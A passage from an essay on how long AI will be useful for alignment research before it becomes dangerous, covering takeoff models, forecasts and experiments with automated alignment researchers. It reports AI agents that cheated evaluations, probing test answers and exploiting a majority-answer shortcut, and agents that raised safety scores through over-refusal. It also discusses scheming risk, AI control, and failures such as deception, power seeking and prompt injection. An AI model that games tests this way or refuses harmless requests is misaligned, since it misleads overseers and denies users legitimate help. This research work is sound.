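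The distinction between greater efficiency and new capabilities also matters for the length of the window. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more copies of a model it can already manage, which provides more alignment labour without necessarily bringing the end of the window closer. New capabilities are more likely to bring it closer, though a very large number of copies could also be dangerous. In practice, developers can turn efficiency into new capabilities, since a company that can train models more cheaply can train a bigger one.

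For Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran simulations that varied the initial speed-up from automation, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve on fixed hardware. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. So if the gap between the window's edges is worth three years of progress at recent rates, AI would more likely than not cross it within a year of full automation.

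They estimated the limits from interviews about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, followed by reviews of the results. In the comments, Davidson accepted that the real uncertainty was far wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

### Whether scarce computing power limits the speed

AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplies the supply of ideas a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas may have to wait to be tested. Sceptics of a fast takeoff add that researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same amount of progress will take more and more experiments.

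Davidson set out a precise version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists often describe production with a formula in which a parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour and α is the weight given to computing power. When ρ is negative, K sets a ceiling on the speed of progress, however much labour is added. If computing power and labour have equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|) times the current speed. In support of the objection, Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4, and therefore a ceiling of about six times the current speed. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the current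 speed.

Davidson doubts that these numbers carry over to AI. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. I think Davidson's best reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not.

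A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments has fallen sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress did not slow. Davidson expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. In that range, scarce chips make little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do.

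Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by shifting their spending towards computing power, that suggests the two are substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where a value above 1 means the inputs can replace each other. But experiments may have to grow along with frontier models, in which case each useful experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

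The data cannot show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work with an intermediate case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Since only the labour grows in a software explosion, the effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. They propose experiments to settle the matter, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) adds that some innovations help only at large scale, which would make fast progress hard without bigger training runs, but it calls the evidence shaky.

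Allowing for bottlenecks, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The window could be short even if bottlenecks prevent growth that fast. At the current rate of four doublings a year, a four-doubling gap takes a year to cross. If bottlenecks capped progress at six times that rate, crossing the gap could take as little as two months, and with a cap of 32 times, eleven days. Diminishing returns would lengthen both figures.

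### What companies report about their own speed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology outlet IT Home describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

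That is a very fast rise, but it measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the tasks Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other tasks, so the true effect could be larger. Another limitation is that the ratings come from the company's own models.

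The amount of code written is a less direct measure of progress. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported in October 2026 that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more code of little value. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, Anthropic accepted in June that an earlier eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a survey, 130 employees estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company thought the truth was somewhat lower.

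An accurate figure for staff productivity would not settle how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. The disagreement is again about compute bottlenecks. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, if doubling progress takes a fortyfold increase in labour, ρ is about −1, close to the strictest economic estimates. If it takes a fivefold increase, ρ is about −0.35.

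Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the bottleneck by saving computing power. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Google DeepMind looked more directly at whether its AI progress had sped up. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.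 However, a steady trend can be consistent with a large contribution from AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without additional research labour, and AI may have supplied that labour.

The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own. He gave no figure for the speed-up, and the four models are variants of one family with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive steps in capability. His remark may still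 reflect a real change since October, or only a greater willingness to credit AI for progress that was happening anyway.

### What outside measurements show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. They can still show whether models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, so a new training method explains it at least as well as automated research does.

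The evidence for a more recent acceleration is mixed. In a 2026 review, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reported that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that the jump might come from a larger model and so might not last. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's scores. Epoch's August result came too early to capture whatever Kavukcuoglu was referring to in November.

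IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only keep the current trend going. Eth and Davidson's model can produce this outcome with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Software then improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the annual gains AI was already making from software and hardware combined. Progress might also slow for reasons outside the model, such as a shortage of data or a failure of skills learned on checkable problems to transfer to messier ones. In that case the window would pass at roughly the pace of recent years, which is already fast compared with the pace of legislation.

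### Whether an early, slow takeoff is safer

If a slow takeoff gives people more time inside the window, it might be worth reaching the window sooner to cross it more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many at the company think the safest combination is short timelines, meaning that very capable AI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case for this view without fully endorsing it.

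The essay argues that a late takeoff is less likely to be slow, though it grants that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still. One reason is that chips accumulate while AI research is held back, so once AI becomes capable enough, companies can put a huge stock of hardware to use at once. The essay calls this a compute overhang. The growth model supports this reasoning. With λ = 1, four times as many chips means four times as much automated research labour, which shortens the first doubling from 12 months to 3. At r = 1, the four-doubling window then lasts 12 months instead of 48. By the same reasoning, a company that develops capable AI earlier but also buys chips as fast as it can loses much of the benefit.

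The argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it. The essay's reasons are that researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, that regulators tend to respond to technology that already exists, and that society could adapt by using it. One commenter's impression was that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. Another estimated that a pause now would gain six months at the current level of AI but lose three months later. If both are right, the pause would be a net loss, but it would be a net gain if time during takeoff were less than twice as valuable.

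The value of the later time depends on the kind of work. In the growth model with λ = 1 and a given r, crossing the gap takes a fixed total amount of AI research labour. A developer that runs four times as many copies supplies that labour in a quarter of the time. If it gives a constant share of AI labour to alignment, it gets the same amount of alignment labour from a fast crossing as from a slow one. But a fast crossing leaves less calendar time for human review, slow experiments and political decisions. Extra months during takeoff are therefore most valuable for work that needs both a powerful model and human work that can't be sped up, such as checking the quality of the AI's alignment research. Earlier months may be worth more for security upgrades or new institutions that take years to build.

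The most common-sense objection in the comments is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies have some control over when capable AI arrives, but the speed afterwards depends largely on the technology. The commenter who made this point still favoured moving faster, and used invented probabilities to explain why. If fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, acceleration might reduce humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs largely determine the speed and alignment is only tricky, acceleration might raise that chance from 5% to 50%. The possible gain in the second case is much larger than the possible loss in the first, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much of takeoff speed comes from overhangs.

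The essay also assumed that coordination would be easier early on, while frontier developers were few, Western and unusually cautious. By 2026 IFP was recommending that the United States work out guidelines with China for managing rapid gains in AI capability. An early start helps only if developers don't use AI to speed up development, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind report that they already use AI to help build its successors.

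## Forecasts of when the window opens and closes

A growth model can suggest how long the window might last, but not when it will open. Hardly anyone has forecast the opening or closing directly. Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of skill at AI research, which bears on when the window opens because alignment research needs many of the same skills. For when it closes, the nearest substitute is a forecast of when AI will outdo top human experts at everything, including hacking and weapons design. Unless countermeasures could contain such an AI, the window would have closed by then, and perhaps much earlier.

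### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. On that schedule, a window that opened with automated coding would last less than a year.

*AI 2027* follows a faster schedule than its authors expected. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the schedule resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's announcement that suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year.

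Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat their forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the window's lower edge. A critic pointed out that, on Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimates, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

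The authors now work as the AI Futures Project and revise their dates regularly. One of their milestones is the "automated coder", an AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Lifland's median, which had been in the early 2030s, moved earlier by a similar amount.

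In August the group added a simpler method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes. If AI makes programmers v times as fast, the method assumes that v − 1 grows exponentially, doubling every D months. The time until v reaches the level V of an automated coder is then

t = D · log₂[(V − 1) / (v − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were v = 2, D = 5 and V = 20, which put the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. The result depends heavily on v. A METR experiment had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound, which delays the automated coder until spring 2030. Anthropic's staff survey from April 2026 gave a v of 4, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those figures put the automated coder in early 2027.

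### The November 2026 revision

Three months later METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after the company gave it extensive access to internal data. It estimated that capability was rising about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure where it had been furthest behind.

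Almost nobody had forecast this acceleration. In the August model, the chance of one this large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, roughly, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their extrapolations for this milestone range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest uses only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, and the latest extends the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar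 work will arrive before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's estimate implies for researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the rate at which capability grows. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding those algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settled on about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported informally. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

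The window would already be open if Anthropic's alignment researchers had gained anything like a tenfold speed-up, but no public evidence shows that they have, and in January Leike reported little progress on the fuzzy parts of their work. The estimate for the company as a whole is also hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's result may also not hold for other companies, since Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress a month earlier.

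METR also offered some evidence on when the window closes. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Company targets

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman warned that "we may totally fail at this goal," according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

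On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI was on time by its own definition and measurements. Such an intern would help more with experimental alignment work than with conceptual work.

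The second target may have become easier. In 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a fully autonomous researcher that could run projects on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The 2026 announcement describes one that can work under human supervision. A supervised researcher would still fit the window, since supervision is one of the countermeasures that keep the window open.

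Anthropic more boldly predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Forecasts from outside the companies

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely AI research and development was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts said 20% and the superforecasters said 8%. METR later estimated an acceleration of about twofold at Anthropic, with threefold at the top of its range, which makes both forecasts look low. Neither has been shown to be wrong, because the deadline has not passed and events with an 8% chance do happen.

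Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about alignment research, where machines often can't check the answers.

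The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

Greenblatt's forecast is the only one here about the length of the window itself. He found it plausible that takeoff would be slow enough to leave more than half a year to a year in which AI is at least very helpful for safety work, if people make reasonable efforts at elicitation. He estimated that the expert-beating AI discussed in *Against Muddling Through*, running at about 50 times human speed, might give a company about 3 million years of labour a year. If a fifth of that went to alignment, six months would provide as much work as 10,000 top experts could do in 25 years. But he assumed that these systems were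 already well aligned, and he thought there was about a 40% chance that such systems would scheme by default.

| Forecaster | Made | Method | Forecast | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Scenario | Automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Both |
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Survey | Threefold speed-up by 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Lower |
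| Greenblatt | After March 2025 | Judgement | Over half a year to a year of very helpful AI | Length |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Company target | Intern by September 2026, researcher by March 2028 | Lower |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Growth model | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Lower |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Extrapolations and growth model | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Lower; upper |
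| Patel | November 2026 | Judgement | Best AI researchers matched within a couple of years, best experts in every field by 2030 | Lower; upper |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Judgement | 20% chance of AI beyond any expert before 2029; full automation in 2040 | Upper |

The entries for when the window closes all concern what AI can do, not whether countermeasures would fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to forecasting such a failure when he warned of severe damage within 6 to 12 months.

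### Whether safety research will speed up first

Unlike the forecasts above, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* separates alignment research from the rest of AI research. It predicts the order in which AI will speed up different areas of research tenfold compared with today, but not the dates. The author spent about a week on the forecast and urges readers to take it lightly.

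The author chose five areas of safety research and five of capability research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Higher ratings mean that AI can speed up the area more easily. The ratings combine the author's judgement, formed partly by skimming papers, with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, in a ratio of five to three. Each area's score is the weighted average of its seven ratings.

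Capability research scored higher, averaging 6.45 against 5.21 for safety research. The capability scores were 7.35 for software that lets models act as agents, 7.09 for training and inference efficiency, 6.22 for data generation, 6.21 for post-training methods, and 5.37 for pre-training algorithms. The safety scores were 5.93 for tests of dangerous capabilities, 5.78 for AI control, 5.53 for interpretability, 4.76 for scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise stronger AI), and 4.04 for alignment theory. Pre-training algorithms scored below three of the safety areas. The two highest-scoring safety areas mainly help people detect and contain dangerous AI, so an early speed-up there would do more to raise the window's upper edge than to solve alignment.

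Averaging the published ratings within each group shows where the gap of 1.24 points comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Routine engineering over new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
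| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |

Clear feedback is the largest advantage for capability research. Safety research has an advantage nearly as large, because it needs more labour and less computing power. The weights are the author's guesses, but capability research stays ahead under moderate changes to them. It also stays ahead if the scheming factor is removed, and barely stays ahead if the feedback factor is removed instead. The weight on the compute factor would have to more than double for safety research to come out ahead.

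A commenter objected to the ratings for task length, arguing that checking whether an AI has improved at week-long tasks may take a week. Capability research would therefore slow down as models got better, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks that last minutes or hours. The commenter later decided that this was really a point about feedback. The argument doesn't apply to researchers working on efficiency, who hold capability constant and so don't need to measure it. It also doesn't apply to pre-training researchers, who already have a quick measure in perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

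The objection has merit, but it does not overturn the forecast. If the feedback ratings for the other three capability areas fell to the safety average, the gap would shrink by half, to about 0.6 points. Safety research also has this problem to some extent, because its short experiments are only substitutes for giving an AI a real chance to seize power.

Other commenters suggested that safety research might benefit more from large amounts of mediocre AI work. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use, but control researchers can learn a lot from many mediocre examples of an AI inserting a back door into code. The method also leaves out how well each kind of work can be divided among many AI workers and where it is delayed by human approval. The author adds that a big enough jump in AI ability could speed up every area almost at once, so their order would hardly matter.

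### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Forecasts change too much for a developer to rely on them to know when the window will open. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo first expected an intelligence explosion in 2028, then an automated coder only in late 2029, then the automated coder in mid-2028, and then a superhuman researcher in 2027. These changes are larger than the six months to a year that Greenblatt expects the useful period to last.

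Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on coding speed-ups, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have chosen them to fit its existing views. Lifland and his colleagues revised their expectations in November because of the same METR report that led Cotra to revise hers. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and both posts draw on Anthropic's figures. If METR misread the redacted evidence, these November forecasts are all wrong.

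Many of the forecasters also have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit if investors and recruits expect rapid progress, and Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to call for an urgent pause or slowdown. That is a reason for caution, but their record doesn't suggest a consistent bias. The AI Futures Project expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in the autumn of 2026.

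Better data would not settle every disagreement, because the milestones are only loosely related to when the window opens and closes. A forecaster could predict exactly when the automated coder will arrive and still not know whether AI can do good conceptual alignment research, or whether a company's security will hold. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, so its dates don't account for attempts to keep the window open.

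## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

Forecasts of when the window opens rely mostly on AI's skill at AI research in general. A more direct test of whether it has opened is to give AI systems an alignment problem and compare their results with people's. Researchers working with Anthropic did this twice in 2026, and both times the AI systems scored higher than the human researchers.

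The implications of that for the lower edge of the window depend on how much of the research the AI did. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, from "research automation", in which AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Writing test scenarios for a model and scoring its responses is an example of the first. In April 2025, Hobbhahn thought AI could already automate many safety pipelines, but was much more sceptical that it could automate research.

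### A weak model teaching a stronger one

The first experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model makes mistakes, and the aim is to get the strong model to do better than its teacher by drawing on what it already knows. The researchers measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

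PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after the teacher trains it, and C is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers instead. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and could read the others' findings in a shared forum. The copies came up with their own methods, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000.

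Hobbhahn had expected research on supervising stronger AI to be harder to automate than most capability research, because it still needed new concepts. But in this experiment, people had already done much of the conceptual work by reducing the problem to one number that a computer could calculate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, says the researchers chose the problem partly for that reason and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

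The gains held on some other tasks but not all. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the model by half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure is therefore little evidence of how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. The researchers also suspected that their way of drawing out the strong model's knowledge was too crude.

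The agents sometimes cheated. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents found correct answers by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the cheating entries they caught, but they had let the agents submit answers without limit, so even agents that didn't cheat could tune their methods to the test. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence of a real discovery than the 0.97.

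### Ten measurable alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that a deployed model might show. For each one, AI agents trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) to behave better. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark secret to see whether the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar test.

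| Failure | What the model does | Secret test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback from users on new questions |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by an attack | A new family of attacks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Tasks that involve software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | New text-based games |
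| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under EU data protection law |
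| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Reward against ethics in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a literature survey that other agents had prepared. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and submit its code. If a monitor approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents could search the web and use almost any training technique, but they could not train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

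On each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark result was the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions, which prevented an agent from winning by doing very well on a single benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would get zero.

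The agents made progress on all ten failures, but the amount varied widely. Their best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the model while a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The ratings improved for almost every failure, but a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7 despite the excellent benchmark results, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well.

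A smaller study came closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with more than ten failures.

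### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

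That comparison favors the agents. The people wrote down a method without seeing any results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, saw every score and kept the best, which was probably also one of the luckiest. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The difference in price may matter more. An agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour. A team of agents that can try 150 ideas in a weekend could be useful even if its ideas are no better than a person's.

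Neither the agents' ideas nor the people's were especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they took from the literature. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. AI judges rated the agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking about as novel as the human ideas.

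The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents apparently did not need a person to tell them which method to try, though they did need people to decide what to measure.

### What the scores leave out

In one test, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 12%. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

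The agents also found that a model scores as safer if it refuses more requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this, so in two week-long runs on larger models they rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller of these models, the best rejected method scored 48.0 and the best acceptable one scored 21.6, so without this check the agents would have chosen a much less helpful model.

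The check on general capability in the main experiment was looser. The researchers tested each trained model on samples of general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by around 11 points and still pass. All ten reported methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which is a substantial loss for a model meant for use. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

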